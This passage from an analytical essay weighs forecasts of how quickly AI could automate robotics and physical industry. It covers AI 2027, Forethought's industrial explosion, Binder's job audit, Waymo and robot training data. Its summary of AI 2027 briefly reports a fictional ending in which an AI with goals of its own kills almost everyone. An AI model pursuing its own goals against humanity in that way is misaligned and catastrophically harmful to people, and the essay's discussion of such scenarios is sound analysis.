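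Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 people had worked full time on robotics for fifty years, for a total of a million researcher-years. An AI company that ran 100,000 copies of its model at ten times human speed would add another million every year. That extra labor seems important, since much of what people achieve over decades comes from having that much time to work. But the copies would have only one year's worth of experiments to learn from for each million researcher-years, while the human researchers had fifty. Copies of one model might also share its blind spots, so many of them could spend a lot of effort on the same wrong idea.

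For most of the field's history, engineers also could not train large networks on camera images. So the fair comparison is with the years since about 2012, which is a short record from which to conclude that human-level talent isn't enough.

So the historical objection succeeds against the idea that robotics was only ever waiting for somebody clever. It does not show that a very large and very fast research force would achieve little now. That depends on what limits progress today, and experiments can measure it:

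| Test | Result that favours the researcher argument | Result that favours the objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI and human experts write software for the same robot with the same data | The AI's robot does clearly better, or does as well after far less work | The AI needs as many rounds of testing as the experts |
| More AI agents work with the same number of robots | Progress speeds up | Agents wait for robots, and progress depends on the number of machines |
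| The AI develops a method in simulation | It works on the real robot with little correction | Each real robot needs weeks of further adjustment |
| A person controls the robot remotely | The person succeeds where the robot's own policy fails | The person fails too, so the hand or its sensors must improve |
| A robot learns something it could not do before | A new idea made the difference, with the same data and hardware | An old idea worked once there was more data or a better machine |

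The second test comes closest to the disputed point, because it distinguishes a shortage of thought from a shortage of machines. The first is easy to misread, because if the AI only equals the experts, the result confirms only what the argument already assumes, unless the AI got there much faster. A person's success by remote control is ambiguous too. It would support, for that task, Moravec's 1999 view that mechanical arms were already good enough for manual work and only the artificial brain was lacking. But people can make up for a clumsy hand by working slowly and watching closely, and a robot that has to work fast enough to be profitable may still need a better hand.

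## Forecasts of a fast robot buildout: AI 2027 and Forethought's industrial explosion

Moravec's paradox doesn't tell us how long physical skill will lag behind research skill, but some forecasters have put dates on the gap. The best-known forecast is probably *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and its Chinese rival. In one of its two endings, the companies race, and an AI with goals of its own kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer. Both endings include a robot boom in 2028.

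### From AGI to a million robots a month

In the AI 2027 scenario, the company OpenBrain announces in July 2027 that it has achieved AGI, and its AIs then build better successors. In the slowdown ending, they turn to robots around February 2028. By then the newest model beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine 400,000 copies of it thinking at 75 times human speed. The scenario covers robot design in one sentence: "The design of the new robots proceeds at superhuman speed." After that, the AIs are slowed only by physical work, such as buying equipment and transporting machines.

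The American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones, where they waive the usual regulations so that AIs can build up industry quickly. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts buying car factories. American plants build about a million cars a month, so AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. It projects a million a month by the middle of 2028, counting humanoids, self-driving vehicles and specialised factory equipment. In May, the new robots match or exceed human dexterity in most kinds of movement, and they finally pass the coffee test. The Pentagon gets the first ones, and there are still too few to take everyone's job.

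The race ending reaches a million robots a month somewhat later, at the end of 2028. The AI directs factory workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses, and most new capacity goes into building more capacity. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, and by early 2030 robots and factories cover large parts of the ocean.

Some of these figures are rough. The 100,000 figure assumes one robot per car, and at that rate a million robots a month would take every car plant in the country. If monthly output stood at 100,000 in February, it would have to double about every six weeks to reach a million by the end of June. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year if fully self-sufficient, and somewhat faster with trade, so growth this fast would have to come mostly from converting existing factories. They acknowledge that no country has ever converted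 assembly lines so quickly, and that the pace they project is about five times that of conversion in the Second World War. They argue that it would be possible because nearly a million superintelligent managers could be on video calls with every worker and supplier at once.

AI 2027 bases its one-year doubling partly on a comparison of weights. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year, which weigh 1.5 million tons. If the building weighs as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it weighs about 600,000 tons, so the factory produces more than twice its own weight in cars every year. But a car plant assembles steel, battery cells and chips made in other plants, and those plants need mines and power stations. The weight of the finished cars is therefore weak evidence of how long the whole network would take to copy itself.

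### Why the AIs design robots so fast

In AI 2027, robots reach human dexterity ten months after AGI is announced. If that were right, leaving physical skill out of the definition of AGI would change the date AGI arrives by less than a year.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the claim about superhuman design speed. They write that the AIs still need real-world experiments, but substantially fewer than human roboticists would. In their scenario, the AIs have also developed excellent simulations and ways to transfer skills from simulation to real machines, and by 2027 companies such as Tesla have produced large fleets of robots, which supply far more data than before.

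This is the researcher argument, and the speed limit on research shows how much it assumes. By May 2028 the AIs have made "decades of design progress". If that means twenty years of progress, and the work began as early as July 2027, they did it in ten months, a speed-up of 24. Under the simple formula, the physical share can then be at most about 4%, even with infinitely fast thinking. If the work began only in February 2028, the physical share would have to be below 2%. Running tests in parallel would relax these limits, but the AIs would need a lot of robots to test on. The third reason in the footnote was meant to explain where those robots would come from, but it looks weak so far, because Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* describes humanoid production as growing rapidly from a "tiny, anomalous base".

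The footnote's claim that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments is plausible, though nobody knows how many fewer. The AIs that design the robots are already well past the best human researchers, so the story is weak evidence about an AI that only matches them. For such an AI, the ten months would also have to cover building something smarter.

### Later dates, same speed

A July 2025 note to *AI 2027* pushed back its authors' median for a superhuman coder, an early milestone in the story, by a year and a half. A November 2025 note added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), recommends what governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement it would have arrived in 2030, compared with December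 2027 in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

The expected pace of robot production does not seem to have slowed. In the new scenario, the participating countries confine AI-run industry to monitored economic zones and let robot production grow at most fourfold a year. That still allows production to double every six months, twice as fast as in the self-sufficient zones of the earlier story. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000, more than humanoids cost today. So the plan assumes that robots will be good enough by then for buyers to want far more than the law allows. A footnote estimates that even with these limits, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every sixteen months or so on average.

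### Ten times the output without better robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) sets out the economics behind this kind of forecast. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls it a rough research note and says its confidence is low. It expects physical production to take off after AI research does, and more slowly, because data on physical tasks is scarce, robot technology improves more slowly than AI software, and building a factory takes far longer than copying a trained model.

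In the first of its three stages, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI advises each of them as they go, improves the process and coordinates large projects. Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three factors:

- Individual workers become about 2 times as productive. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
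- Firms become about 3 times as productive, since the top firms already exceed the average by that much.
- The manual workforce grows about 2 times, as AI pushes office workers out of their jobs.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to "about 10X". But the factors probably overlap. Top firms are partly ahead because they employ better workers and own better machines, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. An AI supervisor also can't give every firm the machines that the best firms have. If the first two factors together came to 3 and the third to 1.5, output would be 4.5 times as high. That would still be a very large gain, and it would require no progress in robotics. But millions of people would have to take instructions from an AI all day, and Forethought concedes that the speed of the change would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

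### The one-year doubling

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Forethought says that demand for physical labour "could drive the development of robots" able to automate it fully. It reasons that AI direction can make human work only so efficient, and that once those gains are used up, anyone who builds a good robot will make a fortune. But demand does not guarantee an invention. Demand for a cure for Alzheimer's disease has been enormous for decades, and there is still no cure.

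Once robots can do everything, networks of factories can build more factories and more robots. Forethought measures the speed of this growth by how long the world's robot population takes to double. The latest doubling took six years. Forethought expects the first doublings with AI in charge to take about a year each, an estimate it reaches in two ways.

Forethought puts more trust in a method that estimates how long factories take to produce their own value. The method divides the value of the buildings and machines by the value they add each year. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Forethought mistakenly prints billions), which gives 2.1 years. Forethought thinks superhuman management could cut that time by a factor of two to four. It expects the savings from running day and night to outweigh the cost of labour, which the calculation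 leaves out. The result is a year or less.

The division is crude, but its smaller errors partly cancel. It leaves out the output of new factories, and if owners reinvested that output continuously, the capital would double in 1.4 years. It also ignores wear. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to about 1.8 years. A bigger problem is that much of what American manufacturers make is food, medicine and fuel, none of which can become a factory. The calculation assumes that owners could switch all that capacity to making machinery and would leave nothing for consumers.

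The other method estimates how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. The example is a robot that costs $100,000 and does manual work as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot would work three times the hours and, with AI direction, do twice as much per hour, so its labour would be worth $240,000 a year and cover its cost in five months. But doubling the robot population in five months would mean building factories in weeks, and they now take a year or two. Owners would also have to recover a factory's cost within one doubling instead of spreading it over perhaps ten years. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. The same appendix concludes that the first doublings would take "a few years", so the one-year figure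 is only a rough central guess.

Damon Binder reached a similar estimate in 2026, concluding from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. His estimate is not fully independent of Forethought's, because Forethought thanks him and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting its first method. His claim that robots will follow once AI can do cognitive work rests on a job-by-job audit of physical work.

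Forethought's two calculations start from today's physical technology and an AI that controls robots as well as people control their own bodies, so they assume the conclusion of the operator argument. The one-year figure estimates how fast robots would multiply after someone has solved the control problem. The calculations don't estimate how long after AGI that would happen.

### Five years of doubling

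The starting point matters as much as the doubling time. The table shows how many robots there would be after five years of steady doubling. One column starts from 100,000, slightly more than all the humanoids manufacturers had made by 2025, according to Forethought. The other starts from 12 million, a year's output at the *AI 2027* rate of a million a month.

| Robot doubling time | Basis | From 100,000 | From 12 million |
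|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | Latest doubling of the world's robots | 180,000 | 21 million |
| 2 years | Past growth of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | 570,000 | 68 million |
| 1 year | Forethought and Binder | 3.2 million | 384 million |
| 6 months | Limit in the AI Futures Project plan | 100 million | 12 billion |

The American workforce is about 170 million people. If the number of robots doubles every year, a fleet that starts at 12 million outnumbers the workforce in the fourth year. A fleet that starts at 100,000 is only 2% as large as the workforce after five years and takes almost eleven years to catch up. The car factories matter so much in *AI 2027* because converting them would replace about seven years of doubling.

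The doubling time may shorten as production grows. Forethought reasons that if robots cost half as much to make, their number grows twice as fast. In most industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and ten times, and for the economy as a whole, after about three doublings. If robots follow the economy-wide pattern and their number doubles in a year at first, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. In five years, the robot population would double eight times and grow 256-fold, compared with 32-fold if the doubling time stayed at one year.

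If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so it must break down at some point. Forethought uses biology to estimate how fast doubling could get. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, and small things are generally faster to build than large ones. Its third stage is therefore nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build a very wide range of structures. Forethought estimates that a twentieth of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, which leaves room for many doublings before energy becomes the limit.

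This part of the forecast has the least evidence behind it. In most of the industries behind the cost figures, output took years to double, so each doubling came with years of research. If robots double every few months, there is much less time to learn between doublings, and because some research is physical, faster thinking could make up for only part of that. Forethought warns that if one essential type of equipment gets cheaper more slowly than robots do, it could hold up all the rest.

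### Objections and replies

*AI 2027* runs very smoothly for a story about heavy industry. No robot design fails in the field, no key supplier goes bankrupt, and workers do as the AI tells them. *AI 2027* explains in general terms that it had to follow one concrete path, and that many other branches were explored. It also estimates that the year in which AI overtakes humans could go up to five times slower or faster than depicted. But a story in which every step goes at its most likely speed is usually faster than what happens, because one badly delayed step can hold up everything after it, and finishing another step early rarely makes up the lost time.

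Another objection is that physical bottlenecks will slow the AI down however clever it is. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, separates bottlenecks on AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from bottlenecks on automation, such as factory build times and regulation. He writes that the scenario disputes the first kind. Its argument about the second is mostly in footnotes and relies on special economic zones, purchases of existing plants, and very good management. Epoch AI reports that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China but more than two years in most Western countries. So a one-year doubling is conceivable in China once the converted factories are full, but in the United States it depends heavily on the zones working as the scenario assumes.

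The forecasts don't depend much on robots being humanoid, a shape some critics doubt is good for a worker. Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid, because most equipment suits human workers, but expects designers to move away from that shape later. In the *AI 2027* slowdown ending, many of the robots cannot move around, and Kokotajlo and Lifland describe them as new kinds of machine tool. The critics' objection does weaken Forethought's second doubling estimate, which starts from a humanoid that works as well as a person and costs what today's much less capable humanoids cost.

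### A slower path, one job at a time

*Android Dreams*, a scenario from November 2025, has robots producing half of world GDP by 2045, about fifteen years after they overrun the planet in the race ending of *AI 2027*. It calls 2026 to 2030 "the Vertical Era", in which a company picks one job and trains robots for it. Waytek, a fictional American company, buys cheap Chinese hardware and collects data by teleoperation on a simple task, such as sorting packages. When its robots reach 80% of human performance, it offers their labour to a sorting facility. Other companies copy it, while sceptics point out that Waytek's robots cannot generalise or reason.

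At this stage, progress comes from recorded practice at one job, without a superhuman researcher. Robots trained this way can earn money long before they match people, because a cheap robot can be worth using at 80% of a worker's speed. But a company has to collect new data to move from parcels to laundry, and again to move to kitchens, which keeps growth slow.

The two scenarios differ most over how much data and testing each new job requires. If every job needs its own data and trials, robots spread at roughly the pace of *Android Dreams*, and an AI that matches top human researchers helps mainly by reducing the work in each round of data collection and trials. If an AI can learn an unfamiliar robot and an unfamiliar job about as quickly as a person does, most of those rounds become unnecessary, and the number of robots becomes the main limit.

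## Could a general AI run the machines we already have?

People who make the operator argument expect any AI that can do all remote work to learn an unfamiliar robot as quickly as a person does, because running a robot from a distance is itself remote work. Their argument has three premises:

1. People learn to operate an unfamiliar machine by remote control in hours and become skilled in months.
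2. An AI that can do everything a remote worker does will learn this at least as well.
3. With a competent operator, the machines people already know how to build can do most useful physical work.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes includes the second premise in his definition of AGI. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025) describes a system capable of founding companies, doing research, learning new skills and "using arbitrary teleoperated robots after very little practice". Any system that meets this definition would therefore be able to operate robots.

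An answer in the online discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* defends the third premise. It argues that robots under human remote control can already fold sheets, move boxes and get around a cluttered room, and that they cost little compared with a salary. It concludes that if a cheap program could run such a robot as well as a person can, with the same sensors and hours of practice, billions of robots would be at work within a few years. Another participant replied that people are still much cheaper than robots for many jobs.

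Damon Binder defends all three premises. He points out that surgeons, air traffic controllers and plant operators already do "physical" jobs without touching anything. Doing every kind of remote work takes real-time control, spatial reasoning and learning on the job, and a system with those skills could learn to operate most machines. He admits that someone could define AGI as covering paperwork and programming but not machine operation, though he doubts that AI will develop that way. Practice would also be less of a burden for an AI, because even the hardest machines take people at most several thousand hours to master, and once one copy of an AI has learned a machine, every copy could have the skill.

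If this works, it would also change how robot skill spreads. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola compares a language model running a robot to a puppeteer. Engineers now fit each type of robot with its own model, which is slow work. A language model in the cloud would need only a software update that gave it access to the robot's sensors and motors. Isola adds that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems.

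### Binder's audit of physical work

Binder tested the third premise against a list of jobs. He first asked which jobs an economy needs if the aim is to build more of itself. US input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others. Binder kept those purchases, replaced the workers with equivalent robots and computer chips, and calculated which industries would remain. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate the result. Most services almost disappear, along with the waiters, doctors and babysitters people usually mention in debates about automation.

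He then broke the remaining occupations into tasks using O*NET, a US government database, and weighted each task by the number of people who do it. Finally, he sorted the tasks by what a general AI would need in order to take them over:

| Kind of task | Share | Example | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible from a desk | Just over half | Keeping a plant's production records | An AI on a computer |
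| Operating a machine | 6% | Driving a crane | Cameras on the crane and an AI sending the control signals |
| Reading or inspecting | 8% | Checking a gauge | A fixed sensor, or a drone that makes the rounds |
| Moving and handling things | 33% | Picking parts out of a bin | A robot with an arm and gripper |

Binder puts half of the manual third in factories, 32% outdoors in what he calls field work, and 18% in maintenance and repair.

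A robot arm that follows a fixed script can't do some common factory tasks, such as picking jumbled parts out of a bin. But the arm is strong and precise enough, and an AI controlling it could look into the bin, choose a part and try again after a miss. Planning an arm's movements and fitting it into a production line now costs several times as much as the arm itself, and the AI could do much of that work too. Factories already have machines for many of the finer steps, such as automatic screwdriving stations that detect a crossed thread from the twisting force, so the robot only has to bring the parts.

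In field work, an ironworker catches a steel beam hanging from a crane, lines it up and bolts it in place. No robot on sale does this. Binder sketches a boom lift, the machine that raises workers in a basket, with arms in place of the basket and drones to watch the alignment. He calls developing it ordinary engineering, and it may be, but someone still has to design it. So for field work, about a tenth of all the tasks, the operator argument depends partly on the researcher argument.

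A repair technician has to get to a broken machine, work out what is wrong and fix it. Much of the difficulty in automating this is the diagnosis, which Binder considers clearly a job for a general AI. He is fairly optimistic that a roughly human-shaped robot could do the rest, since it could use the same tools and fit through the same openings as a person.

The percentages are less certain than they look. Binder weights tasks by how many people do them, not how long they take, so an electrician who files one report and spends the rest of the day wiring counts equally towards the desk share and the manual share. The manual share of working time could be well above a third. Binder also sorted the tasks by his own judgement, and someone else might sort many of the borderline ones differently. Feeling a bearing for looseness, for example, could count as inspection or as handling. For construction,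 Binder says he has not graded each task by how hard it is to automate, as a rigorous answer would require. The audit also leaves out most of the work people see around them, including cooking and nursing, which a robot economy may not need but a government worried about jobs has to count.

### The tasks that resist

Binder guesses that if everything had to run without people today, engineers would fail to automate a few percent of the tasks and could automate a larger share only awkwardly. He is least sure about work done by feel. A technician who reaches behind a flange to seat a connector relies on touch because the connector is out of sight, and today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. Wire harnesses, the bundles of cables inside cars and appliances, are also difficult. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape the wires, but none can route a whole harness, because cables have no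 fixed shape and nearly every harness is different. He also counts the most dexterous handling among the difficult tasks.

He argues, however, that hands as good as ours are unnecessary for most work. People who have lost an arm can farm, weld and work in construction with a split hook, two rigid fingers that they open and close with a cable. This is good evidence that intelligence can make up for a crude gripper. It is not quite a test of working without feeling, since the wearer still senses the pull of the cable through the harness on the shoulders. (Brooks thinks touch matters far more than Binder allows, a dispute that turns largely on training data.)

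Engineers could also redesign equipment to remove some of the difficult tasks. They could run cables where a machine can reach them, and build modules that slide onto locating pins and connect through fittings designed for robots, as they already do for subsea equipment. When something fails, a robot could replace the whole module, which is how airlines and data centres often handle repairs. The delicate work then happens on an open bench, or the owner scraps the part. These changes are easiest to make in new plants, and older equipment will remain cramped and awkward until somebody replaces it.

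People could do the tasks that the machines can't. Binder notes that if automation cut the labour needed in construction to a tenth, the existing workforce could support ten times as much building. This is Amdahl's law, with human labour as the limit. Likewise, if 3% of the work stayed manual, the same workforce could support about 33 times the output, and more if former office workers joined in, directed by an AI. So a few tasks that are hard to automate would hardly slow the first years of a boom.

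Jobs that still need human hands matter more when the question is whether AI could do without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes self-sufficient AI as a system of factories, mines and robots that could keep growing with no human labour. Such a system would need a robot or a redesign for every one of these jobs, even plugging in a connector behind a flange.

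### Can a large model react in time?

A cup that slides off a 75-centimetre table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a model that takes two seconds to look at an image and choose a command cannot catch it. Isola lists this delay as a remaining limit and attributes it to slow models and the internet connection between the model and the robot. Running more copies of the model doesn't help, because each copy has the same delay.

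Many jobs don't need quick reactions. A robot can turn a valve or stack boxes by moving, pausing to look, and moving again, as people do when they control a distant machine over a slow link. But a robot that pauses before every movement does less work per hour, and some tasks don't allow pauses. Someone pushing a stiff plug into a socket adjusts the force throughout the push, and a robot on two legs has to balance constantly.

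Binder suggests two ways around the problem. Future models might run many times faster than a human thinks, or a slow model could decide what to do while a small, fast network controls the movement, a setup several companies already use. He expects these small networks to be fairly easy to train, because most fine hand movements last only a second or two and a fleet of arms, or a simulator, can repeat them a huge number of times.

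But the second solution gives up part of the operator argument because it requires training again. If each kind of robot needs a fast network trained on that kind of robot, someone has to collect the data and deal with the sim-to-real gap. The general AI might do that work very well, but it would be acting as a researcher rather than an operator.

Suppose an AI designs excellent experiments but controls machines badly when given a camera feed and a joystick. Then the second premise, that an AI able to do a remote worker's job can learn to run machines at least as well as a person, fails. Erdil would expect this, since he thinks AI will master research before physical skills. Binder could consistently reply that this AI is not AGI in his sense, because remote work includes flying drones and running cranes. But then matching top researchers is not enough for the operator argument. Until the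 AI learned live control, predictions about robots would have to rest on the researcher argument.

Such an AI could still write motion scripts for existing factory arms, watch the line and rewrite a script after a fault, since none of these tasks requires split-second reactions. Binder expects factories to work roughly this way anyway, with the most capable models stepping in only when something goes wrong. Slow reactions would therefore limit the AI most in repair, field work and handling soft objects, where a script written in advance soon stops matching the scene.

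### Evidence from remote-controlled robots

Having people operate robots is the best test of the third premise, because it shows what a robot's body can do regardless of its software. Binder cites a *Wall Street Journal* visit to 1X, where an operator in a virtual-reality headset had the company's household humanoid, Neo, load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. Recent software also suggests that simple hardware can do difficult tasks. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of handling tasks he thought were beyond current systems, and within a few months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with plain cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since published a harder set, which robots have not yet done.

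The companies choose most of these tasks. Binder saw no heavy or forceful tasks in the demonstrations and notes that choreographed videos are weak evidence of reliability. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* similarly complains that most videos of humanoids at work leave out the people standing nearby. This selection is less misleading about the robots' bodies than about their software, since a body that can fold one shirt can presumably fold another.

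If current robot bodies are good enough, it is odd that so few people earn a living by operating them remotely from low-wage countries. Whether this would be profitable depends heavily on how long the robots last. Neo costs $20,000. If it lasted 12,000 working hours, it would cost about $1.70 an hour, and an operator paid $3 an hour would bring the total to $4.70. An American manual worker who earns $40,000 a year costs about $20 an hour, so the robot would break even at a little under a quarter of the worker's speed, before repairs. But if it wore out after 1,000 hours, the robot alone would cost $20 an hour and would lose money even at the worker's full speed.

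So the scarcity of such jobs is some evidence that today's humanoids are very slow under remote control, break too often, or both. It isn't conclusive, because the machines are new, remote control is clumsy, and few families want a stranger watching their kitchen through a robot's cameras. Olson, in *Robots are coming, but with humans at the controls*, expects many robots to need human steering in their first years of work, so the jobs may yet appear. Binder adds that companies have had little reason to build tough general-purpose bodies without software that could use them. If he is right, a good AI operator would create demand for better bodies, but companies would still need time to build them.

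How reliable a robot must be also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Binder says a factory process that runs correctly 99.9% of the time is fine if the AI notices the exceptions. An arm that handles a part every ten seconds would fail about once every three hours, and the AI could pick up the dropped part. On a building site, failing that often could kill someone. Errors also build up over a long job. A repair with 20 steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time, succeeds only 82% of the time unless the robot notices and corrects its mistakes.

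A robot can have trouble telling what has just happened. *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024), an essay on why robots are harder to program than software, points out that a robot may not know whether the light came on after it flipped the switch, or whether it flipped the switch at all. Its motion sensor gives similar readings when it rides a lift down and when a crane hoists it up. A general AI would reason better about what probably happened, as a person would, but it would have to work from the same poor readings.

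### How long driverless cars are taking

Driving should be one of the easiest cases for the operator argument, because the car already exists and its controls are simple. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in early 2026, and it now operates in 15 markets. This tenfold growth began about fifteen years after the project did.

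Binder blames the slow spread of driverless cars on the limits of today's AI. Waymo has to map each new city and adapt its software, which a driver with human-level intelligence would not need to do. This is a fair point, so driverless cars are a poor guide to how long an AI with general intelligence would take to learn to drive, though they are a better guide to what happens after it has learned.

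Waymo's cars still rely on people for help. Its remote staff assisted stopped cars in California about 162,000 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about 4 times per 100 rides, or roughly once every 200 miles. Waymo could still expand because a small staff can look after a large fleet. In the same way, an AI that operated robots and needed help once an hour could be profitable long before it could work alone.

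Regulators can also stop an operator that works most of the time. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get round police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo had already halted freeway driving for more than two months earlier in the year. A general AI would probably understand a construction zone better, but it would still have to convince the regulator.

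A shortage of cars does not seem to have been the main limit on Waymo's rides in California in the summer of 2026. Waymo drove 18% more miles there in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and it drove nearly half of its miles without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing cars for new areas. By September, weekly rides were only about 8% above their April peak.

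An AI that ran factory arms would face fewer of these delays. A fenced-off arm endangers few people, needs no permit from a transport department, and can stop without blocking a road, so its owner can put it to work while it still makes mistakes. Household robots and building machines are more like cars, so an AI operator would probably spread through factories first and reach homes and building sites years later, even if it could do the work there from the start.

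## Training data and the sense of touch

An AI that cannot control a robot in real time has to train a policy to do it. Training requires examples, and the internet does not supply examples of movement as it does of language. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that people don't post instructions for moving your arm to clean a greasy pan, since everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. Online videos show people scrubbing pans, but they contain no joint angles or motor commands and give little indication of how hard the person pressed.

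### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (*Science Robotics*, 2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many people working with many robots had collected in under a year. At one year of data per year, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

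Goldberg takes the first figure from a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and does not derive it, but it is easy to check. The largest openly documented language models of 2024 trained on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), which is about 11 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 90,000 years to read that much.

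The amount of robot data depends much more on what one counts. Parcel-sorting machines made by Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, recorded 22 years of data in four years. That is far more than the one-year dataset, but all of it shows the same kind of work. Goldberg wants recordings that vary in task, object and place.

Other collections have grown quickly since his editorial. Generalist, a start-up that trains robot policies, reported 270,000 hours of data on people and machines handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces in its November 2025 post, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026 it had more than 500,000.

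| Recordings | What they show | Hours | Years, played end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's comparison | People steering robots | About 9,000 | 1 |
| Ambi Robotics, by early 2025 | Robots sorting parcels | 190,000 | 22 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | People handling objects, mostly through wearable devices | 270,000 | 31 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | The same, on a larger scale | Over 500,000 | 57 |
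| YouTube | Video with no record of forces or motor commands | 307 million | 35,000 |
| Goldberg's target | Text and images | 877 million | 100,000 |

In November 2025 Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours of data a week, or about 59 years' worth per year. At that pace it would reach Goldberg's target in about 1,700 years, or in ten or eleven years if the pace doubled annually. The company said that collection was accelerating, but its totals work out to an average of only about 10,500 hours a week over the next five months.

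The target for robot data may be far too high. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 13 years and can drive, cook and assemble furniture. Robots can also start from models that have already learned from web data to recognize a teapot. But hours of reading are hard to compare with hours of robot video, much of which shows a table that isn't moving. Jang, who led AI at the humanoid maker 1X when he wrote about the difficulties of programming robots, lists "too many tokens" as one of robotics' problems, whereas teams that build language models have too few.

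Goldberg expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, and he does not predict that it will take 100,000 years. He wants to speed it up with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning step-by-step algorithms based on geometry and physics. Combined with trained networks, these could make robots reliable enough to earn money, and the robots would record data as they worked. Waymo and Ambi both do this, with people stepping in when a car can't handle a situation or a machine drops a parcel. Goldberg has a stake in Ambi's success, but his proposal also strengthens the argument that AI researchers would quickly solve robotics, because writing and testing such algorithms is mostly cognitive work.

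### Brooks's case for touch

Rodney Brooks thinks that robot companies are collecting the wrong data, as he explains in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). The companies hope to repeat the successes of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all improved enormously once networks could learn from huge amounts of data. But engineers had first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods developed for telephone networks. Image networks took their structure partly from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys, and language models work on text already divided into tokens.

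Brooks argues that people have long recorded sounds and images and sent them elsewhere for others to hear or see, but have no comparable way to capture, store and replay touch. So, he argues, nobody knows which parts of the touch signal a robot needs.

The signal is also rich. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. They differ in whether they respond to steady pressure or to changes, and in how large a patch of skin they cover. Other receptors in the muscles and tendons sense stretch and force. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles with the matches, fails to pick one up from the table, and takes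 four times as long.

The videos show how much people use touch, but they are weaker evidence about robots. The woman had learned to light matches with feeling in her fingers and then suddenly lost it, whereas a robot could learn from the start with whatever sensors it has. She also succeeded in the end. When a reader of the essay suggested that other sensors might replace touch, Brooks replied that he did not disagree. His claim, which is much narrower than his title, was that ordinary cameras alone, as Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure were planning to use, would not be enough.

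Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from a factory worker's, and gave the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and pulling out the right object without looking. A camera outside the bag would not help a robot do this, however many videos the robot had learned from.

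Brooks expects that no one will profitably deploy humanoids with even minimal dexterity for more than ten years. He sells wheeled warehouse robots, and complains that investors ask him why they should fund these when humanoids are about to take over. But his argument about touch can be judged separately from his business.

### How companies collect data now

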